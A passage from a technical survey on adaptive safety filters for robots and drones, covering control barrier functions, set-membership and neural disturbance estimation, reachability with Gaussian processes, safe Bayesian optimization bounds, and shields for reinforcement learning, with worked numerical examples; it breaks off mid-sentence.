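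*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) describes the same general problem, which is that applying classical adaptive control directly to barrier functions can make controllers overly conservative. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) links the estimator's update to the safety margin and proves that the resulting filter always permits every command that its worst-case counterpart would.

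### Narrowing the range of possible values

The robot has more room to move when it can rule out large drifts. Lopez and colleagues rule them out with set-membership estimation, which keeps a range of possible values instead of a single best guess. Each measurement eliminates the values that could not have produced it.

In the wall example, the drift is the measured speed minus the commanded speed. If the result is 0.5 with an error of at most 0.1, the drift lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a second measurement gives 0.45, the drift lies between 0.35 and 0.55. The drift must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.4 and 0.55.

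| Possible drift (m/s) | Margin m, with γ = 2 | Resting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 m | 7.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 cm | 9.89 m |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.6 cm | 9.94 m |

The margin is proportional to the square of the largest error, so a range one-tenth as wide needs only one-hundredth of the margin. The range can never grow, which keeps the hard guarantee valid during learning, as with the robot that maps a building with fixed walls.

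Speed measurements are often noisy, so *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) uses an integral form of set-membership estimation, which compares changes over a period of time. For the robot, the change in position over one second, minus the distance it was commanded to move, gives the drift. If each position reading is accurate to 1 centimetre, the drift is accurate to 2 centimetres per second. Readings taken a hundredth of a second apart would leave an uncertainty of 2 metres per second, which is too large to be useful here. The paper's filter guards against every parameter value still in the shrinking range. In the wall example, such a filter would need no extra margin m and would stop the robot at 9.95 metres.

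Lopez and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of an aircraft flying the first half of an Immelmann turn, a half loop that leaves it upside down. The filter had to keep the pitch rate below 50 degrees per second while two aerodynamic constants were unknown. With set-membership estimation, the aircraft reached 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate, and the ranges of possible values for the two constants shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%. Without set-membership estimation, the robust adaptive filter was about as cautious as Taylor and Ames's modified version, though it did not chatter.

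### Safety without correct estimates

In a second simulation, the aircraft pitched gently up and down, and the range of possible values for one constant shrank by only 16.5%. Lopez and colleagues explain that the manoeuvre did not vary the pitch rate enough to narrow the range further. The aircraft still stayed within its limit, because the proof requires the true value to lie inside the range but does not require the range to narrow.

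Taylor and Ames's cruise-control example shows why parameter estimates often do not need to converge to the true values. Their car must keep a distance of at least 1.8 times its speed from the car ahead, and its rolling resistance depends on three unknown constants: a fixed force, a coefficient of speed and a coefficient of speed squared. At a steady speed, many combinations of the three give the same total force, so the correct combination cannot be identified from the data. The filter does not need the correct one, because they all predict the same braking at that speed.

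An estimate that is good for safety can be bad for performance. In the wall example, the safety estimate ends at 2, and a controller meant to hold an exact speed would perform poorly with that value. Taylor and Ames therefore keep two separate estimates, as do Lopez and colleagues. Lopez and colleagues also pause the performance estimate while the filter is overriding the controller. Otherwise the controller would learn from errors that the filter causes by design.

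Some designers want the true parameter values. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compute a near-optimal controller as well as a safe one. The method needs a known bound on the parameters and a period of sufficiently varied motion, and it stores and reuses the data from that period.

### A buffer based on tracking error

With set-membership estimation, a robot whose movements vary little may keep a wide range of possible parameter values, and therefore a wide safety margin, for as long as it runs. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) avoid this in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* by tying the margin to an error that the controller can measure.

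The controller simulates a robot, called the reference model, that behaves as the designer wants and has no unknown drift. An adaptive controller makes the real robot follow the simulated one. The filter keeps the simulated robot far enough from the wall to allow for any distance the real robot is ahead. If the real robot is 30 centimetres ahead, the simulated one must stay at least 30 centimetres from the wall, so the real one cannot pass it. Standard adaptive control theory shows that the gap between the two robots shrinks to zero even if the estimated drift remains wrong. The buffer then shrinks to a small value chosen by the designer, even if the robot's motion is not varied.

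The method still needs a known range for the parameters, and it uses the worst case in that range while the gap is closing. The unknown forces must also be "matched", meaning they act where the command acts, so the controller can cancel them directly. The safe region also cannot be too narrow. In a tight corridor, the real robot could be near one wall while the simulated one is near the other, and the two would need opposite commands. A second version drops the width requirement and allows for an unknown mass, but its command can chatter.

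Fisher and colleagues simulated a 1.1 kg mass on a spring and damper of unknown strength. Its planned path ended inside a pillar, so the filter had to intervene. All the methods avoided the pillar, but the new filters went closer to it than those of Taylor and Ames and of Lopez and colleagues, whose distance from it depended on how wide the initial parameter ranges were. Adding set-membership estimation greatly reduced the older robust filter's excess distance and stopped the chatter in the second new version. The new methods still followed the planned path most closely, but by a smaller margin, so part of their original advantage came from comparing them with an older method that lacked its best component, set-membership estimation.

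### Neural networks on a 38-gram drone

All these methods assume that the designer knows F(x), which describes how the unknown constants affect the motion. Designers rarely know this for wind that varies from place to place. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) replaced this term with a small neural network that learns the difference between a simple model of the drone and its actual motion. The filter ran 100 times per second and used the network's latest prediction with no margin for error.

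They directed a 38-gram Crazyflie quadrotor around a circle of radius 0.8 metres, while the filter was meant to keep it at least 1 metre from the centre. A fan blew air across part of the route at 18 km/h. In a follow-up, *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) added a margin and flew the same kind of drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in wind of 7.62 m/s (27 km/h) from three fans.

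Both papers compare the network with the adaptive filter from *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022). "High order" means that the filter can enforce a limit on distance even though the drone's commands set its acceleration. The researchers gave this filter two guesses at F, one in which the wind's effect varies with position and one in which it is constant.

| Controller | 2025: time in violation | 2025: average distance | 2026: time in violation | 2026: average distance |
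|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, no wind | 0% | 0.06 m | 0% | 0.13 m |
| No adaptation or added margin | 31.1% | 0.09 m | – | – |
| Robust margin, no learned wind model | – | – | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, F varies with position | 47.2% | 0.05 m | 53.1% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive, F constant | 45.4% | 0.04 m | 53.0% | 0.06 m |
| Neural, learning in flight | 35.3% | 0.07 m | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, trained beforehand | 15.9% | 0.04 m | 0.41% | 0.14 m |

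The 2025 figures cover the parts of the circle where the wind had the most effect. The average distance from the boundary ignores which side the drone was on, so a small average may mean that the drone was well controlled or that it was often just inside the forbidden zone.

The network that learned in flight spent more time in violation than the non-adaptive filter, although the 2025 paper describes its method as improving safety during flight. The network also went deeper into the forbidden zone, to roughly 0.67 metres from the centre, compared with 0.81 for the filter. After the first minute, the network followed the boundary more closely, but a filter that aims exactly at the boundary crosses it whenever its prediction is slightly wrong. In a simulation with a constantly changing disturbance, even the pre-trained network was in violation 68.5% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the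 non-adaptive filter, although the network's excursions were much smaller.

Pan and colleagues call one cause of these violations "learning delay". The network trains while the controller runs, so the controller has to use the last finished version until training ends. In their timing tests, a network the size of the one they flew took 1.33 seconds to train on ten seconds of data.

The wall example shows how far a robot can move in that time. Suppose the robot is resting at 9.9 metres with a learned limit of 0.6 when a gust raises the drift to 2. It passes the wall after 0.07 seconds and is a metre beyond it after 1.33 seconds. A robot with a fixed worst-case limit of 2 would have been resting at 8.5 metres. The extra space would have seemed wasted in calm air, but it would have let the gust push the robot towards the wall without carrying it past.

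### Adding a margin to the network

*Neural Barriers* handles prediction errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin from a model's recent errors. The controller records errors on data that the network has not trained on, giving more weight to recent ones. It finds a bound that 90% of the weighted errors stay below, then requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within that distance of the prediction. If the network predicted a drift of 0.5 and the bound were 0.2, the robot would stop at 9.8 metres. The bound updates ten times per second and the network about twice, so the margin can grow before the network has adapted to a gust.

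In the 150-second flights of 2026, the online network spent about 0.6 seconds in violation, the robust filter about 0.1 seconds, and the older adaptive filters about 80 seconds. Wind made the robust filter keep 14 centimetres further away on average than it did in still air, and the online network recovered 11 of those centimetres. Despite its extra half-second in violation, the network may be the better choice if the boundary already includes a generous clearance, but the robust filter is better if the boundary is the surface of a wall, even though it also spent some time in violation. *Neural Barriers* describes the robust filter's worst-case bound as an online estimate from observed data, so that filter was not a completely fixed limit either.

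Collecting more data before the first training reduced violations. The online figure in the table is for a network that first collected at least 2,400 samples, or 20 seconds of flight. A version that began training after 500 samples was in violation 1.43% of the time.

The safety guarantee is probabilistic, despite the words "at all time" in the paper's abstract. The 90% is how often the true disturbance lies within the bound, so the bound may be wrong a tenth of the time. Most of those errors are harmless because the drone is not always near an obstacle, and the disturbance does not always push it towards one. The flights also used an approximate bound, which is valid only if the controller can calculate acceleration well enough from noisy measurements.

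Pan and colleagues also derived a bound that doesn't use that approximation but assumes limits on how abruptly the disturbance and the motion can change. This bound was very cautious. In simulations with one obstacle and a changing disturbance, the online network kept an average distance of 2.62 metres with this bound and 0.36 metres with the approximate one. The robust filter, which the network was meant to improve on, kept 1.59 metres, so the version with the better proof left less usable space than the robust filter in these simulations.

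### Disturbances that do not fit the assumptions

The theorems for the older adaptive filters assume that F is right and that θ is constant. The filters' 53% violation rate shows how much depends on those assumptions, but it does not disprove the theorems. In the 2026 simulations with a single obstacle, the filter had no violations under a steady pull towards the obstacle when it had the right F and a carefully tuned gain. With a constant F, it was in violation 91.8% of the time, though the violations were small. When the disturbance changed over time, even the tuned filter with the right F was in violation 42.5% of the time.

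The same F made the estimates diverge when there were several obstacles and a steady push away from them. The simulated robot ended up nearly five billion metres from the obstacles on average, so the table lists zero violations.

Theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, handle unknown forces that the command cannot cancel directly. They construct a family of barrier functions, one for each possible model, and use the estimate to select among them while adjusting the adaptation gain online. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) covers both unknown parameters and bounded outside disturbances for discrete-time controllers, but someone still has to supply the bounds.

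A wrong bound can lead to a larger safety violation with an adaptive filter than with a fixed one. Suppose the designer assumes a drift of at most 2, but the true drift is 3. The fixed filter lets the robot settle at 11 metres, 1 metre past the wall. Taylor and Ames's original filter, with its minimum gain of 0.2, lets the robot reach 22.5 metres before the estimate has adjusted.

Set-membership estimation can sometimes reveal such a mistake. If a faulty reading puts the drift between 0.1 and 0.3 and a good one puts it between 0.4 and 0.6, no value fits both. This shows that an assumption has failed, and the controller can return to the original wide range. But a robot that relies on the first reading and stops measuring will end up at 10.2 metres. A slowly changing drift can also leave the learned range even when every reading is correct, so a controller that permanently discards values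 is safe only if the drift is constant.

### Commands that the actuators cannot deliver

Even a correct model does not help if the robot lacks the power to carry out the filter's commands. Suppose it can reverse at no more than 1 m/s and the drift towards the wall is 1.5 m/s. With a worst-case drift limit of 2 m/s, the filter's command falls below −1 m/s once the robot passes 9 metres. The robot reverses as hard as it can, still moves forward at 0.5 m/s, and reaches the wall at 10 metres two seconds later. If the filter used the exact drift, its command would first exceed the robot's reverse speed at 9.5 metres, only one second before the robot reached the wall.

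The robot cannot stay safe indefinitely from any position on this line, because the drift is stronger than it can counteract. The function h = 10 − x is therefore not a valid barrier function, whatever update law is used.

Taylor and Ames's cruise controller keeps its calculation solvable by allowing the command to exceed its stated limits at a penalty. This is reasonable when the limits exist for the passengers' comfort, but not when they are the physical maximum of the brakes. Fisher and colleagues place no limits on the command in their proofs and leave such limits to future work.

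Learning can at least give an earlier warning. If the robot measures the drift at x = 0 and reverses at full power, it has 20 seconds before it reaches the wall, which may be long enough to land or drop an anchor.

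## Robots that learn a model of their own disturbances

Most adaptive barrier filters need a formula for how an unknown constant affects the motion. There may be no such formula for a drone flying in shifting air close to the floor. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) instead let the robot measure how far its motion departs from a simple model and recompute its safe set from those measurements. They tested the method on quadrotors (four-rotor drones), and in one experiment they switched on a fan that the model did not include.

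### Safety as a game against the disturbance

The drone had to avoid the floor and the ceiling of a space 2.8 metres high. Its model gives the vertical acceleration as

acceleration = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and the constants k and k₀ come from a test on a weighing scale. The disturbance d stands for everything the model leaves out, and it may vary with height and speed. The designer does not know d but assumes a bound on it, such as ±1.5 m/s².

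Reachability analysis finds the states a system can be forced into by treating the problem as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the drone as far as possible from the floor and ceiling, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance, within the bound, to bring it as close as possible. The safety value function V is the smallest distance the drone will ever be from either surface if both sides play perfectly.

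Suppose the drone can accelerate upwards at 4 m/s² on full thrust, and the disturbance can push it down at 1.5 m/s². In the worst case, it slows its descent at 2.5 m/s². If it is falling at 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 metres to stop. At a height of 1 metre, V is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 metres.

As with the braking car, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, here meaning safe against every disturbance within the bound. While V is positive, the learning controller may apply any command. When V reaches zero, the filter applies the command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance.

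Fisac and colleagues also prove that the drone can stay safe even if the bound is wrong in some states, because the controller can hold the drone at any higher level of V. For example, if the bound is wrong in states where V is below 10 centimetres but right wherever V equals 20 centimetres, a controller that intervenes at 20 centimetres still keeps the drone safe. However, it is difficult to know when to intervene early.

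### The cost of computing the safe set

To find V, a computer lays a grid over height and speed and first sets V at each point to the distance from the nearer surface. At every point, it then finds the best thrust against the worst disturbance and looks up V at the state this leads to. It keeps the smaller of that value and the point's own distance, and repeats the process until the values stop changing. The drone then only has to look up V in a table during flight.

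With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Recomputing the table during operation is even harder. According to *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), earlier work on updating safe sets could handle only about two variables. The paper's method makes the update at least ten times faster by splitting the system into smaller parts, starting each computation from the previous answer and using grids that adapt to the problem.

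Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the approximation alone does not guarantee safety. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* combines a predicted value function with online disturbance estimates to protect a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot.

### From model error to a disturbance bound

Each time the drone measures its acceleration, it can subtract the model's prediction. If the model predicts 1.0 m/s² and the drone measures 1.6, the disturbance at that height and speed was about 0.6 m/s².

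Fisac and colleagues turn these scattered errors into a bound with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole function and the uncertainty at each point. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the disturbances at two states should resemble each other. Theirs has the form

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the disturbance, r is the distance between the two states, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. After a single measurement d₁ at state x₁, with noise of standard deviation n, the estimate at any other state x is

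mean = k(x, x₁) d₁ / (s² + n²)

variance = s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + n²)

The 95% bound is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This example ignores the drone's speed and sets s to 1 m/s², n to 0.3 and ℓ to 0.5 metres. Before any measurement, the bound is ±1.96 everywhere. If the drone measures 0.6 at a height of 1 metre, the bound there narrows to between −0.01 and 1.11. Half a metre lower, it runs from −1.26 to 1.93. The measurement barely narrows the bound at the floor, where it runs from −1.87 to 2.02.

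The computer calculates this bound on the disturbance at every grid point and solves the game again. A narrower bound gives a larger safe set, so the learning controller can operate in more states.

### Checking the model between updates

Solving the game again can take seconds to minutes, during which the drone relies on an old bound. Fisac and colleagues therefore keep comparing new measurements with that bound, a step they call online guarantee validation. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a forerunner of their framework, had already used real-time checks of the model on a quadrotor.

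Suppose the old estimate of the disturbance at some state had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a bound of ±0.98. If new measurements move the mean to −0.5, the probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound falls from 95% to 83%. If they move the mean to −0.8, it falls to 64%. Once the probability drops below a threshold the designer chose, the filter overrides the learning controller, even if V is still well above zero. The safe command moves the drone towards higher V, and the learning controller gets control back if the probability recovers.

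The theorem requires the check to cover every state on a level set of V, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. The flights used a check of the current state alone, which needs less computation but guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment.

### The quadrotor flights

In the first experiment, the researchers set all the learning controller's weights to zero, so it had to learn to fly the drone from scratch. They started the drone in mid-air, with a target height that alternated between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres. The bound stayed at ±1.5 m/s² throughout. The drone immediately went into free fall, and the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller could make the drone climb towards the target. After 60 seconds, the drone was roughly following the target, and it never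 crashed during the experiment.

The filter also slowed the learning. For a few seconds after the filter stopped the fall, control switched rapidly between the filter and the learning algorithm near the edge of the safe set, much as in the pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues. The algorithm could use only the results of its own commands, so it learned little while the filter was in control.

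In the second experiment, the drone updated its bound. It collected data for 10 seconds, spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set, and switched to it. This set was too large because the drone had too few data to compute an accurate bound. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the validation check intervened several times to keep it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the first. After that, the check did not intervene again.

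The third experiment used a lighter drone and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers turned on a fan on the floor that pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was stronger lower down. The drone used some of its thrust to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion. Without validation, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, but with validation it detected the mismatch near the floor, retreated and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

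The fan experiment compares only two flights, so it gives no failure rate. The difference between them was large, though, and it came from checking the bound, since the researchers had turned off recomputation of the safe set for both flights. In the second experiment, recomputation made the filter too permissive, and the check compensated. These flights therefore support adding a model check to a fixed bound more strongly than they support letting the bound shrink.

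Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, applied a related idea to a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. The robot learned by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, while a reachability filter became more cautious where the robot's motion departed from the model. The filter works with "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn from another controller's commands. That should avoid some of the waste in the first quadrotor flight. Lu and colleagues report that the robot learned in the real world with "minimal human intervention", but this does not establish that the adaptive filter prevented more violations than a fixed one would have.

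### Narrowing the margin by inferring intent

A car can also treat a person crossing the road as a disturbance, but if it guards against everything the person might do, it may hardly be able to move. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) studies a filter that rules out some of those actions as the car learns what the person intends.

In the simulation, the person may be a pedestrian, who moves along the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who moves in one direction at up to 8 m/s. The person may be heading to any of nine destinations. The car updates the probability of each possibility as it watches the person move. If the probability that the person is on a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against Segway speeds. An exact version of the filter is safe as long as the person's movement always stays within the range the filter still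 allows for.

The filter is based on the same game as the drone's, but its state includes the car's beliefs as well as the positions and speeds. This state has 18 variables, far too many for a grid, so a neural network has to approximate V.

In 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, the car with the intent filter avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored intent, it was safe in only 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. This is odd because the second filter guards against more actions, and an exact worst-case filter should be at least as safe from any state in its safe set. Perhaps its network approximated V badly, or many trials began in states from which it could not guarantee safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the intent filter compares with a well-built fixed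 one.

The opponent also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's probabilities close to even. The car's inference failed in 475 of a further 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 (71%) ended unsafely. Of the trials in which the inference held, 100 (about 0.5%) ended unsafely.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether the inference would be correct. The car uses the filter only if the classifier predicts that it will be. Otherwise, the car hands control to the driver or switches to a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected just under 5% of starting states. Among the accepted ones, failures fell from 438 to 107 in 20,000, and the certified safety level rose from 97.3% to 99.2%. The inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures.

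This guarantee is soft and covers only encounters like those in the test, with the same opponent. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would usually cause fewer failures. That seems reasonable, but an opponent who had found a different way to mislead the car could cause more of them.

### Why the confidence bound is the weak point

The drone plans for the worst case in its game, but it derives that worst case from a statistical estimate. Schoellig and colleagues list the assumptions such an estimate requires in advance: a prior mean, a kernel, a noise model and measurement errors that are independent of each other. If these assumptions are wrong, the drone can crash even if it solves the game correctly.

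**The kernel is partly a guess.** The example above used a length scale of 0.5 metres. With a length scale of 2 metres, the same single measurement gives a bound at the floor of −0.56 to 1.53, because the longer length scale implies that the air there resembles the air a metre higher. If the true disturbance near the floor is −1.5, only the first bound contains it. A drone that descends at 2 m/s and uses the second bound's lower limit then starts to brake at 58 centimetres, but it needs 80 centimetres to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1 m/s.

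Fisac and colleagues fit the length scale and other settings to the flight data each time they compute a new bound. The settings stay fixed between updates, so the variance depends only on where the drone took its measurements. A surprising measurement then shifts the mean but does not widen the bound. The validation check uses the same kernel, so a poor length scale can make the check unreliable too.

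**The filter limits the data.** A drone that stays away from the floor collects no measurements there, so its bound at the floor depends heavily on the kernel. After the fan came on, the drone retreated from the region it needed to explore to learn about the airflow. More flying at a safe height narrows the bound at that height but does not solve this problem. If the kernel's length scale is too long, the extra data also wrongly narrows the bound near the floor.

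**Errors are often related.** Suppose each acceleration reading has a typical error of 0.3 m/s², and the drone takes 100 readings at one height. If the errors are independent, the average of the readings is accurate to about 0.03 m/s². If a single gust lasts through all 100 readings, the average may still be wrong by 0.3, even though the calculated uncertainty shrinks to 0.03. The method also assumes that the disturbance depends only on the drone's state, which is false if a fan is switched on mid-flight. To handle slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as a variable so that old measurements count for less.

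The 95% probability applies to each state separately. If a drone passes through 20 states with independent disturbances, the chance that all 20 disturbances stay within their bounds is about 36%. A disturbance outside its bounds doesn't always cause a crash, but the 95% figure is not the probability of a safe flight.

### When common practice voids the guarantee

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how badly such bounds can fail. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying one setting after another. An engineer might use it to find the best gain for a robot's controller without trying a gain that makes the robot fall. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the measured performance. It tries a new setting only if the lower end of the bound, with an allowance for how fast performance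 can change, stays above a safety threshold.

The bound is the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. For the guarantee to hold for every setting and at every step, theory gives a valid multiplier of

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, K contains the kernel values for each pair of measured settings, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. B is an upper limit on the function's "RKHS norm", which depends on the chosen kernel and is higher for functions that are larger or more jagged.

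Most theoretical work on SafeOpt relies on older, looser formulas for β, which can make it so large that the algorithm cannot explore at all. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead set β by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula requires a β above 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy datasets and calculated the bound with β = 2. On average, the function went outside the bound at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule of thumb worked well for some functions and very badly for others. The paper describes sampling the data between 0 and 1 but checking the bound between −2 and 2, so many of these failures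 may have occurred where the model had no data.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, or 29%. Yet the conditions were favourable, since in the bound test the model used the same kernel and length scale that had generated the functions. An engineer with a real robot could not count on such a match. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a wrong length scale alone can put the true function outside the class that the theory covers.

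The quadrotor's multiplier of 1.96 is almost the same as the rule of thumb. It gives a correct 95% bound at each individual state if the disturbance is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, whereas Fiedler and colleagues require a bound that holds at all states at once for one fixed, unknown function. Their failure rates therefore do not apply to the quadrotor, which also had its validation check. But they show that the rate at which a "95%" bound holds at all states at once can be far from 95%.

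### Replacing one assumption with another

Fiedler and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from the formula using recent, tighter theory. This restores the guarantee if B is correct, but engineers have no practical way to know B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure such algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical value for B.

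The second repair, called LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The algorithm still uses it to choose which safe setting to try next. To decide what is safe, LoSBO uses only a limit E on the measurement noise and a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings, known as a Lipschitz constant. After measuring a performance y at one setting, it accepts another setting at distance r if

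y − E − L·r ≥ safety threshold

Suppose the measured performance is 8, the threshold is 5, the noise is at most E = 0.5, and performance changes by at most L = 10 per unit of gain. Any gain within 0.25 of the tested one is then safe. If E and L are correct, this is a hard guarantee for any choice of kernel. In numerical tests on several classes of functions, LoSBO also found better settings than the existing methods.

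An engineer often has some idea of L because it has a physical meaning, which is how sharply performance can drop when someone turns a dial. But if the true L in this example is 20, performance at the edge of the accepted range could be as low as 2.5. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the noise limit and L are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

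That paper and *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimate the norm from data. An estimate that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious, and one that is too low can make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from data when safety is a hard requirement, because the algorithm would have to collect the data by trying new settings, which must already be safe.

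## Shields that are proved offline and adjusted in operation

The quadrotor's safe set depended on a statistical model whose assumptions are hard to check. A shield, by contrast, is built from an explicit model and a written safety rule. Before the system operates, a computer uses them to work out which actions obey the rule. A basic shield stays fixed during operation, but researchers have found ways to adjust one without losing the proof that it enforces the rule.

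### The original shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) presents shields for agents that learn by trial and error and may therefore try dangerous actions. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. "Never enter the stairwell" becomes □¬stairwell, where □ means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The designer also supplies a finite model, which lists the possible states and every state that might follow each action.

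As in the quadrotor's reachability analysis, the computer solves a game against a worst-case opponent, which here picks among the possible outcomes of each action. If G is the set of states that obey the rule, the computer starts with S = G and repeats this step until S stops changing:

S ← all states in G with at least one action whose every possible outcome is in S

The final S is the largest invariant set in the model. In each state in S, the shield allows every action that cannot lead out of S.

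For example, suppose a robot moves around the eight cells below. It can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. On ice, it may slide one cell to the right whatever it does.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | dry | ice | ice | stairwell |
| Row B | dry | dry | dry | dry |

The set G contains every cell except A4. On A3, every command may end in the stairwell, so the first pass removes A3. The first pass keeps A2 because a slide from there leads only to A3. The second pass removes A2 because A3 is no longer in S. The third pass changes nothing, so S is left with A1 and all of row B. The shield blocks "right" in A1 and "up" in B2, B3 and B4. Moving onto A2 would not break the rule at once, but the robot might never get off the ice.

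The main drawback, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

This shield is a static limit because the list of allowed actions for each cell never changes. If the ice melts, the shield still keeps the robot off A2 and A3. If the ice spreads to A1, the shield still allows the robot to stay there, although it could now slide to the stairwell. If someone leaves a pallet on B2, the shield lets the robot drive into it, because the rule covers only the stairwell.

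### Assembling a shield from precomputed parts

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, address the problem of the pallet, where the safety rule changes as the robot discovers obstacles. If any of 400 cells may contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to compute a shield for each in advance. The robot could compute a new shield every time it sees something new, but that is slow. Their method splits the work:

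1. Before operation, the computer solves one game for each cell that might contain an obstacle. Each solution lists all the actions that are safe with respect to that obstacle alone.
2. When the robot sees a set of obstacles, the computer takes the corresponding solutions and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.
3. It removes any state that has no actions left, then any action that might lead to such a state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

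The third step is necessary because two shields can each be correct and still conflict. Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in mid-air, is flying towards a fork with an obstacle in each branch. The shield for the left obstacle allows only a right turn, and the shield for the right obstacle allows only a left turn. No action at the fork satisfies both, so the algorithm removes the fork and every action that leads to it, which forces the drone to turn away earlier.

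Within the finite model, the resulting shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch. Any controller that avoids all the obstacles must also avoid each one, so step 2 never discards an action that such a controller could take. Step 3 is faster than a fresh computation because it examines fewer actions.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that could detect obstacles only within a square around itself. The shield treated everything outside the square as an obstacle, so the robot would always be in a safe state when the next shield took over. Similarly, the building-mapping robot described by Hsu and colleagues could always stop within space known to be free.

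Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. During operation, updates took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 random navigation problems for each grid. They found it almost always faster than recomputing the shield, and up to five times faster on the finest grid.

A one-second update may still be too slow, because the simulated robot chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds and the update would last ten steps. The robot never broke the safety rule, as the proof requires, but it sometimes got stuck and made no further progress.

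### Proving a shield safe for unknown parameters

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that learns about its environment while its safety rule stays fixed. An expert writes the shield as a formula containing bounds on unknown quantities and proves that it is safe whenever those bounds are correct. During operation, the system only has to tighten the bounds.

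One case study involves a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose its brakes deliver 1 m/s² on level track, and a downhill slope can reduce this by up to 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the train needs 400 metres to stop in the worst case, and a fixed shield would always assume that distance.

Now suppose the train has established that the slope at its current position reduces braking by at most 0.05 m/s². The designer also knows that this reduction changes by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre of track. The train can stop within 400 metres in any case, so over that distance the reduction cannot exceed 0.05 + 400 × 0.0005 = 0.25 m/s². This leaves at least 0.75 m/s² of braking, which stops the train within 267 metres. It can therefore start braking 133 metres later than with the fixed shield.

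In general, the shield preserves the condition

x + v²/2b ≤ e, where b = B − min(F, y + k·v²/2(B − F))

Here x is the train's position, v is its speed and e is the point it must not pass. B is the braking on level track, F is the largest possible effect of the slope, y is the current bound on that effect at the train's position, and k is the most the effect can change per metre.

Before operation, the expert uses KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to establish that:

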